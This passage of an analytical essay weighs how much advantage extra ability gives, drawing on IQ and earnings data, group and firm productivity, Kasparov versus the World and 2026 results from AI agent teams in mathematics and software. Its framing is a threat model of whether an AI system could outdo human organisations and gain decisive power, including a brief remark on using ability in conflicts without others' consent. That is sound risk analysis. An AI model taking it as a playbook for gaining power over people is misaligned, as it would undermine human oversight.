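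The experiment also included bots that combined items at random. Sharing discoveries roughly doubled the bots' average score, from 51 to 99, but multiplied the students' average by eight, from 181 to 1,461. Social learning therefore did not replace individual ability. The students gained more than the bots from each shared discovery because they could use it to guess what might work next.

Larger groups do not always do better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes, either practising alone or learning from the planes of a previous "generation". Over eight generations, planes flew more than a metre further when each student saw one earlier plane, and people practising alone improved by a similar amount. When each student saw two or four, the planes did not improve,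 even though some of the planes available to copy were better. Students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, probably because they could not keep so much in mind.

They also dispute the standard historical example. Henrich had argued that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut their island off from the Australian mainland, leaving them fewer people to learn from. According to an archaeological review that Fay and colleagues cite, Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including canoes.

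Even so, both experiments point to people's ability to pass on what they know. If passing on knowledge was the bottleneck for our ancestors, chimpanzees are a poor guide to AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues this from how evolution learns. Each animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and evolution takes only one small step per generation. Culture preserves some of what is learned. The essay estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI training does not discard learning this way, so developers have no equivalent bottleneck to remove.

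This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human leap from the same cause, but it does not show that $P(a)$ is smooth. If culture explains human dominance, a modest change in how well individuals copied one another had enormous consequences, with no earlier sign of them in evolution. AI systems already copy one another's knowledge exactly, and Derex and Boyd's result suggests that sharing knowledge becomes more valuable as the individuals sharing it become more able.

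### Clever people and powerful people

Comparing people gives a more direct measure of what ability brings, and Grace's essay collects some evidence. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only a little cleverer than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Many people who become rich and famous through their intelligence, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it rather than using it to make decisions.

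Later Nordic research on income has given mixed results. A Swedish study led by the sociologist Marc Keuschnigg examined the test scores of 59,387 men. Fortune (2023) reported that ability rose with wages up to about 600,000 kronor a year ($57,300), then levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reported that ability was also unrelated to differences in prestige among occupations such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament.

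A much larger study, by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, found the opposite at the top. They used administrative records on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted their findings in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, ability scores rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners, and almost none of that group had the lowest scores. In the figures Cowen quotes, the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above the median earner, who scored half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent.

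One standard deviation is 15 IQ points. If median earners are of about average ability, roughly one man in six scores as high as the typical member of the top 1 per cent of earners, and most of those men earn far less. Low ability seems to keep people out of the highest incomes more reliably than high ability gets them in. Pay in the Nordic countries is unusually equal, so ability may raise pay more elsewhere.

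The evidence on politicians is better than it was when Grace wrote. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, used tests that Finnish men took as army conscripts, before any political career. Men who stood in municipal elections between 1996 and 2017 scored higher than the general male population, and the winners scored higher than the losers. Local politicians were about as able as people in high-skill occupations. Members of parliament scored slightly higher than local politicians on cognitive ability, but considerably higher on personality traits such as sociability and the motivation to lead. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, had earlier found that Swedish politicians were also more competent than average.

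This fits Grace's description of a slightly shifted curve. In Finland, the motivation to lead and a sense of duty best predicted who stood for office. Electing more people with a strong motivation to lead improved a municipality's finances, but the estimated benefit of electing cleverer people was statistically insignificant.

Grace uses chess to reply to the objection that people are too alike for their differences to reveal much about AI. Similarity can hide the importance of a trait. Among adults between 170 and 172 centimetres tall, for example, height hardly predicts who can reach a high shelf, even though height matters for reaching shelves. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 Elo points, so the worst would expect to score one point in 100,000 games against the best. The gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random is perhaps 400 to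 2,800 points. On this measure, humans are spread over a large part of the range.

Her reply shows that people differ enormously in *skill*, but much of the difference in chess comes from practice. A bad player may be as intelligent as the champion but have spent the time on something else. IQ scores do not settle the matter either, because they rank people without measuring how much more one person can do than another. The comparison with shelves is therefore still fair.

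The human evidence still supports the limited conclusion that an advantage of the size found among humans brings a moderate gain in income and influence when others can hire clever people, buy the same tools and call the police. An AI system slightly more able than the best human would probably face similar conditions, if people gave it a place in society at all. But we can't infer from surveys of conscripts what would happen to somebody who thought a hundred times faster than everyone else.

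### Theorems and profits

AI itself now provides a test. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. An internal version of Claude found the core of the algorithm. That result also bears on headroom, because Grace had given computational limits as an example of a ceiling on performance, and many other results in computer science relied on this supposed limit.

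The measured economic effects are small beside these achievements. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying boom in share prices. Even this comes from spending on AI, not from work AI has done. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

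AI's influence has therefore not risen in step with its ability, at least for now. Mathematics is nearly ideal for a machine, because the work is almost all thinking and a computer can check the answer. Besides thinking, most businesses need customers, permits, equipment and staff who know how the company works. Yudkowsky made this point more generally in 2021, saying that technology, cognition and impact do not convert smoothly into one another.

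The gap's implications for the future are less clear. If better thinking can add little to the economy, AI's influence may stay modest even as its abilities grow. But we would see the same figures if companies were slow to change. In that case, AI systems have a growing amount of unused ability, held back by obstacles unrelated to how good the systems are, and its effects could arrive quickly once those obstacles are removed. For example, a hospital could spend three years deciding whether to trust a diagnostic program, then start using it in every ward at once.

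Output and profit are also incomplete measures of power. A system that had learned how to break into a bank's computers would add nothing to either until somebody used it. The economic figures are good evidence that great ability does not automatically bring influence through ordinary commerce, where other people must agree to each step. They are much weaker evidence about conflicts, where one side does not need the other's consent.

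## What groups of people do better than their best member

Many of the rivals an AI system would have to outdo are organisations, so it matters how much more capable organisations are than the people who work in them. A Boeing airliner is far beyond what one engineer could design, while a company of Go players would play about as well as its best member. Most work falls between these two cases.

### Sums, best members and weakest members

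The psychologist Ivan Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often confused what groups accomplish with what they have the ability to accomplish. His model, which Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, used to predict how well groups would answer multiple-choice questions, separates the two:

$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process losses}$$

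Process losses arise when people get in one another's way, or try less hard because others are trying too. These losses can be large: the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that eight people pulling a rope together exerted only about as much force as four pulling separately.

A group's potential depends on how the task combines its members' contributions. Steiner's main classes of task are as follows, with the results we would expect based on *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Oregon.

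| Class of task | What the group's result depends on | Example | Group's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the members' efforts | Shovelling snow | Above the best member |
| Compensatory | The average of their judgements | Guessing an animal's weight | Above most members |
| Disjunctive | One answer that the group picks | Solving a maths problem | Equal to the best member, if the group recognises who that is |
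| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing a mountain together | Equal to the worst member |

There are also discretionary tasks, in which the group decides for itself how to combine contributions.

Large groups have a serious disadvantage at conjunctive tasks, in which every member must succeed. If each person who knows a secret has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it for a year, a hundred people have only a 37 per cent chance of all keeping it, and a thousand people have almost no chance. A firm can reduce this problem by telling fewer people, but then fewer people can help.

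Much of a manager's job is to turn one class of task into another. For example, an expedition depends less on its weakest climber if the strongest climbers carry the heaviest packs. A group can also answer questions better than its best member by voting. If three people each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

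Researchers distinguish weak synergy, in which a group beats its average member, from strong synergy, in which it beats its best. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* notes that groups often struggle to achieve either. But they can do well on tests with many separate questions. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues reported on students who took course tests alone and then immediately retook them in groups. Of the 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member. A student who gets 80 of 100 questions right misses 20, and classmates are likely to know some of those. The groups therefore had wider knowledge than any one student, but this doesn't show that they could answer a question too hard for all of them.

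### What extra people add

Suppose a firm asks $n$ employees for a plan and adopts the best one. If the quality of their plans follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected quality of the best plan, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the curve at quality $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of plans worse than $x$. The formula adds up every possible quality of the winning plan, each weighted by the chance that one plan has that quality and the other $n-1$ are worse.

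The best of 100 plans is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Asking a million people instead of 100 therefore less than doubles the gain. A person whose typical plan is three standard deviations above average does as well at this task as about 450 ordinary employees, and one whose typical plan is five above average does as well as about two million.

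Even these figures overstate the group's advantage, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variance in quality comes from something they all share, such as their training, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, and the best of 100 plans is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average.

Somebody also has to choose the winner. If the correlation between a plan's apparent quality and its real quality is $r$, the expected quality of the chosen plan is $r \times m_n$. With $r = 0.5$, a firm that picks from a million plans gets one about 2.4 standard deviations above average, slightly worse than the best of 100 plans chosen by a perfect judge. A firm with poor judgement at the top therefore gains little from asking more people. (The normal curve may be too pessimistic for inventions, where a few ideas are enormously better than the rest. In that case a wider search pays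 more, provided somebody recognises what it finds.)

Speed has a firmer limit. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up when $n$ workers share the fraction $p$ of a job that they can do in parallel:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

The formula for adding workers has the same form as the earlier one for a machine that thinks faster, with the number of workers in place of the machine's speed. If a job would take one person 100 weeks and 90 per cent of it can be done in parallel, ten people can finish it in 19 weeks, a hundred in just under 11, and a thousand in just over 10. No group can finish it in less than 10 weeks, because the part that can't be divided takes that long.

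But firms usually hire more people to do bigger jobs, not to finish the same job sooner. In 100 weeks, one person could do 10 weeks of serial work and then 90 person-weeks of parallel work. A hundred people could do the same serial work and then 9,000 person-weeks of parallel work, about 90 times as much work in total, although they could finish the original job only about nine times as fast.

Neither calculation includes the time people spend communicating. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If every pair needed to talk for one minute a week, each member of a hundred-person group would spend 99 minutes a week talking. In a group of 2,401, talking would fill everyone's 40-hour work week. The software manager Fred Brooks used the same formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he warned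 that adding programmers to a late project delays it further.

Real organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing work into parts that need little contact and by sending information through managers. A hierarchy of 10,000 people needs only 9,999 reporting links, but information has to pass through several people to get from one part of the organisation to another.

### Kasparov versus the World

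In the best-known contest between a crowd and an individual, Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team. According to Microsoft's *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge “One for the History Books”* (1999), they had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the team played the most popular one. Four young experts coached the team by publishing recommendations, which players could discuss on a forum.

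Kasparov's game against the World was much closer than the result alone suggests. He won after 62 moves and four months, and people who doubt the power of groups often cite his win. But he said he had never put as much effort into any other game, and later computer analysis proved that the position after the World's 50th move was a draw with best play.

The crowd made its decisive mistake at move 54. Three of the four coaches recommended moves that would have held the draw, but the crowd followed the fourth, 15-year-old Irina Krush, whose suggestion lost. The crowd had good reason to trust her. Her 10th move had never appeared in a recorded game and forced Kasparov into a complicated fight, and the crowd had adopted her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. It failed at the hard part of a disjunctive task, recognising when someone other than the usual expert has the best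 answer.

Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* describes how Krush also organised the crowd's thinking with a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and the best arguments for and against them. People could see which lines others had already refuted, so they duplicated less work and could add to one another's analysis. Nielsen notes that Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten Krush easily unless he made a major blunder, so the team seems to have played well above the level of its most influential member.

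It is less clear whether the team played better than its best member. Strong grandmasters contributed analysis, including Alexander Khalifman, who won one of the two rival world titles that summer. Many voters used chess programs, though Kasparov consulted advisers too. He also later admitted reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he knew what his opponents were planning.

Organisation may explain why this crowd did so well. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the calculation above, in which adding people helps much less than improving how they choose. The World also needed a day for each move, so it would have run out of time early in a game with an ordinary chess clock.

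We can fairly conclude from the match (Krush and Regan, 1999) that a well-organised crowd can come close to the best individual at a task that is hard to divide, but the match is not an example of a crowd going far beyond that level.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have a similar factor. If they do, researchers could measure a group's collective intelligence without adding up the abilities of its members.

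In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called $c$, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in results. In intelligence tests for individuals, a single factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

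Each group then played draughts against a computer. The group's $c$ score predicted how well it did (correlation 0.52), but its members' average intelligence (0.18) and its cleverest member's intelligence (0.13) were not significant predictors. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, had similar results and ended with an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted success among 63 people who tried this problem alone, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict the group's success.

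Across both studies, $c$ correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the smartest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and in groups with more women (0.23), apparently because the women did better on the eyes test. It was lower when a few people dominated the conversation. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it.

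These famous results are fragile. In the first study, $c$ mostly reflects performance on the visual puzzles and the typing, which correlated with it at 0.86 and 0.80. Brainstorming correlated with it at only 0.38. Also, a group that didn't try would do badly on every task, and that alone would make scores on different tasks correlate.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analysed six samples from four studies. They concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

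Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the other half of the claim, that $c$ is distinct from individual intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. They also found no support for the idea that more women or more equal turn-taking makes a group cleverer. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that most people without a relevant condition score near the top of the test of reading emotions, so the test may not separate them well.

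The replication record is also worrying. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Their combined results showed a correlation of 0.26 between $c$ and performance on a separate task, so $c$ accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlation for average IQ was only 0.06, but this came from five samples, and earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

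The strongest evidence for the factor comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' skill. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described the group's process as about twice as important as individual skill.

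This body of data is much larger, but all of it came from the team's own studies. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which conflict with it. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fit the results better than one. They also cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles and several factors for tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests.

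Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, returned to the 22 studies and found strong support for a hierarchy with three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Supporters and critics can now agree that some groups are better than others at a range of similar tasks, and that this ability probably has more than one part. They still disagree about how much of it comes from the members' intelligence.

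Woolley and colleagues' $c$ compares groups with other groups, as an IQ score compares a person with other people. Even if they are entirely right, a group could have the highest $c$ in the sample and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats this work and the research on synergy as separate traditions. For comparisons with AI, the stricter standard matters, which is whether a group outperforms its best member. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply that standard to groups of AI agents in *Superminds Test*.

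### Research teams

Groups in laboratory experiments are small and usually work together for only a few hours, so they may reveal little about organisations that last for decades. Science offers a better record, because published papers list who wrote them and citations show which later work used them.

In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, and teamwork increased in nearly every field. Teams' papers were also cited more often, and in science and engineering they were 6.3 times as likely as solo papers to receive at least 1,000 citations.

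This is good evidence that teams now produce most of the influential research, but weaker evidence that they think better than their best member. A team has more friends to cite its work and often more money for research. It also uses more labour. If four people write a paper that is twice as influential as one each could have written alone, they have done better than any one of them would have, but four solo papers would have had more influence in total. A rising share of team papers also doesn't prove that scientists are getting better at teamwork, because experiments may now need more kinds of expertise than one person can learn.

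A team's size seems to affect what it produces. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (who also co-wrote the paper on AI agents and the next intelligence explosion) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests it had replaced that work. If later authors cited both, they counted it as developing existing research.

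Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop recent and already popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between teams of different sizes, so it is not only due to some scientists preferring to work alone. But people were not randomly assigned to teams, and a scientist may seek more colleagues when a project calls for developing existing ideas. The measure of disruption also depends on citation habits, which vary between fields and have changed over time.

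The result nevertheless fits Steiner's classes. Developing an idea usually means running more experiments, collecting more data and checking more cases, and people can divide that work among themselves. Having the idea is closer to a disjunctive task. A large team may also have to agree on a project before starting it, which favours ideas that most members already understand. But the "large" teams in this research often have ten people rather than ten thousand, so the finding applies to firms only by analogy.

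### Why firms differ and why they stop growing

Firms with similar resources differ a good deal in what they achieve, as we would expect if process losses matter. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, the gap is more than fivefold.

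Some of this gap reflects unmeasured differences in machinery, prices or workers' skill, but an experiment suggests that organisation also contributes. In the study reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice from management consultants on matters such as quality control, stocks and maintenance. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the other plants. The plants had been missing fairly ordinary improvements, so an organisation can fall well short of its potential for years without anyone in it fixing the problem.

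Economists have also asked why one efficient firm does not grow until it runs everything. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market. Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that one reason internal costs rise as a firm grows is that each layer of management loses or distorts some of the information that passes through it.

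In a firm where every manager has ten subordinates, five layers are enough for 11,111 people. A report from the bottom to the top changes hands four times. If 90 per cent of its useful content survives each time, about 66 per cent reaches the chief executive. If the instruction sent back down loses content at the same rate, about 43 per cent survives the round trip. A sixth layer lets the firm employ ten times as many people, but cuts the round-trip figure to 35 per cent.

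Computers can reduce these losses by letting executives see sales or stock levels directly. They help less with knowledge that is hard to put into a report, such as an engineer's feeling that a design is wrong. Managers may also have reasons to hide bad news, and faster communication doesn't make their reports less misleading.

Human cooperation can extend beyond the limits of a single firm because markets let firms use one another's knowledge without a common boss, as in Farrell's example of car batteries. An economy can therefore coordinate far more people than a firm can, though it cannot easily direct them all towards one plan.

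### How far above one person a firm lies

Organisations outperform individuals most on work that can be divided into parts. If a firm with 10,000 employees lost half its potential to poor coordination, it would still get as much done as 5,000 people when each person's work adds to the total. It can also combine specialist skills that nobody could acquire in one lifetime, and continue a project after everyone who began it has retired. It is reasonable to call the firm strongly superhuman at such work.

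A group's advantage over its best member is much smaller where one good idea or judgement decides the outcome. A large firm can search widely for the best person or plan, which puts it several standard deviations above its average employee, but only slightly above its best one, if at all. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy behaves more like Go than like aircraft design, which seems partly right. Many people can share the work of gathering information about competitors and testing a plan for weaknesses, and Kasparov's opponents showed how much organised analysis can help. But someone still has to choose the plan, and adding analysts does not improve that person's judgement.

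Organisations often do worse than a competent individual at tasks that need a quick reaction, a well-kept secret or consistent care from everyone involved. A government preparing a surprise attack can build a fleet, which no individual could do, but its plan may be little better than its best admiral's, and each sailor who learns the date makes a leak more likely.

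## How AI systems compare with teams and organisations

An AI system can outperform an organisation by doing more of the work that people divide among themselves, or by having an idea that nobody in the organisation would have had. In 2026 AI systems did some of both, mostly in mathematics and software.

### Passing the best person in a field

When progress depends on a few of the best minds, as with Grace's level 10 maths problem, the first AI to surpass the best person also surpasses the whole profession. Grace's essay for AI Impacts treats this as an exception, because she generally expects a somewhat superhuman AI to contribute at most a large part of the effort needed for a particular research project. When she wrote this in 2022, the clearest examples of the exception came from games such as Go, but there are now better ones in mathematics.

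The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Knowing where the zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

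Alpöge contributed mainly at the start. In the statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances begins on 6 October, with a related OpenAI announcement, and ends about six weeks later.

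This looks like a level 10 problem. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve it, and adding more of them would have helped mainly by raising the chance that one had the right idea. It is harder to say whether the AI was only slightly better than the best human, as in Grace's example. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of over 900 pages without AI, though he said it was far from ready. The best human was not far behind if his argument works, but the gap may be decades if it fails. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

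People contributed less to the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's paper reports that Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. But this result is also weaker evidence that Claude outperformed the profession. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and for 27 years computer scientists mostly built on it, while presumably far fewer tried to refute it.

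Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on the same day. An AI system can therefore surpass an entire human profession and still be level with its nearest rival, which is some comfort to anyone worried about a decisive advantage. The result also gave neither company a useful tool, because neither algorithm beats trying every possibility on any problem small enough for a computer to store. Anthropic's does so only on problems with more than $10^{10000}$ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

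OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems. Its model proved that the breakdown can happen, at least in the "forced" case, where an outside force acts on the fluid.

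The Next Web reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked at the same time for about 88 hours. That comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly the number of hours 440 people work in a year. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. If that means between one and ten million, each agent cost about $1 to $11 an hour.

How much the agents relied on human work is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on a related problem. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI took on the proof after learning of the method they were using, and that OpenAI denied all allegations. Even a credible rumour is very useful to someone deciding where to send 10,000 agents, because it suggests that the problem can be solved. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had used the largest group of agents.

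Grace's exception holds up well in these cases, but she also argued that AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools. By that standard, the mathematics profession in November 2026 included Alpöge working with Claude, so the profession proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI had passed what mathematicians could do alone, but not clearly what they could do with AI.

Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well. A group that makes 10,000 attempts gets the full benefit only if it can tell which one is best, and a company choosing between plans has no sure way to do that. A proof-checking program never accepts a wrong proof, so mathematicians can let thousands of agents try and keep whatever passes. The program is less help before a proof is finished, when somebody has to guess which idea is worth another week of work.

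### Teams of agents at work

Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Rewriting his 129-page proof in Lean, so that a computer can check it, needs no new theorem of that importance, but it is an enormous job because every step that a human reader would skip has to be written out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this in 2024, and people expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

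The first attempts failed because, after some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, a problem familiar to managers. The effort succeeded once Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared graph of theorems. The graph records which theorems depend on which others, so an agent can see what to try next. Irina Krush's analysis tree did much the same for the crowd that played Kasparov. In both cases, a shared record let many contributors work in parallel without constantly talking to one another.

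Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, gives some idea of how the team of agents worked. Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day an agent abandoned its planned proof because another agent had found a mistake in it. Two days later, when the team finished a major theorem, three agents saw the news within 25 seconds of one another. The news did not have to pass through layers of managers, because every agent could read the original message and Lean determined whether a proof was complete.

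The agents were less impressive at planning. On the morning of that fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument, but they finished it that evening. One agent also estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that the proof depended on a result that had been estimated to take months.

The agents followed a version of Wiles's argument that later mathematicians had simplified, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The only mathematics people wrote for the project was a one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the agents what to do next. The finished proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, but it is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib.

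Software companies have had similar results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, describes a larger job at GitHub, which hosts software projects. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, an AI assistant for programmers, as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. For a team of eight, that would be 8 to 16 years of human work. The supporting team's time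 also counts, so the saving is smaller than it appears.

This kind of work is much easier to divide and check when a program already exists, because engineers can see what the new version should do, run both versions and compare them. There is no such check for deciding what a new product should do. At GitHub, agents did a large part of a software department's work, but the rest of the company still chose the project and had to deal with the consequences.

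AI agents also avoid the cost of employing people, which limits a human firm however it is organised. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a run that cost $5 million in 2026 would cost about $5,000 in 2031. A firm that wanted another 440 years of human work would still have to pay people for all of it.

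### When more agents do worse

The successes came from carefully organised teams working on tasks that suited them. Experiments give a better idea of how teams do without those advantages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The agents worked independently in the first, were given work by a coordinator in the second, discussed the work among themselves in the third, and had both a coordinator and discussion in the fourth. The researchers tried 180 combinations of team, model and task, and kept the total computing budget the same so that a team could not do better just by using more computation.

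A team of agents with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning task set in a Minecraft-like world, where each step changed what the next one had to work with.

The fixed budget helps explain why. Suppose it allows 100 steps of thought, shared equally among four agents, and each agent uses five of its 25 steps on messages. The team still has 80 steps for a job that splits into four separate parts. On a job whose steps must be done in order, agents that duplicate the early steps may never get past the twentieth. A larger budget would remove most of this loss, but the team still would not be faster than one agent at a task it cannot divide. Amdahl's law limits human teams for the same reason.

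Errors multiplied about 17-fold when the agents in a team worked independently, and about fourfold when a coordinator could catch some of them. Teams gained little or nothing when a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of a task. Better models may therefore do the same work in smaller teams, although their owners will probably give them harder work.

Li and colleagues ran their Superminds Test on MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents with almost no organisation, where no agent had to answer anybody. Their own agents posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of task.

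The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. Li and colleagues found that 98.4 per cent of the posts containing these questions got no comments, and only 0.19 per cent of the questions received a correct answer in the comments. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent correctly.

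In an easier task, the researchers scattered the facts needed for a school arithmetic problem across several comments. Of 103 problems, 93 got no reply from other agents. On the remaining ten, agents made 12 attempts and got 11 right. The easiest task was to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence. Agents did not reply to 35 of the 50 posts. The other 15 got 17 replies, and only 6 of those continued the sequence correctly.

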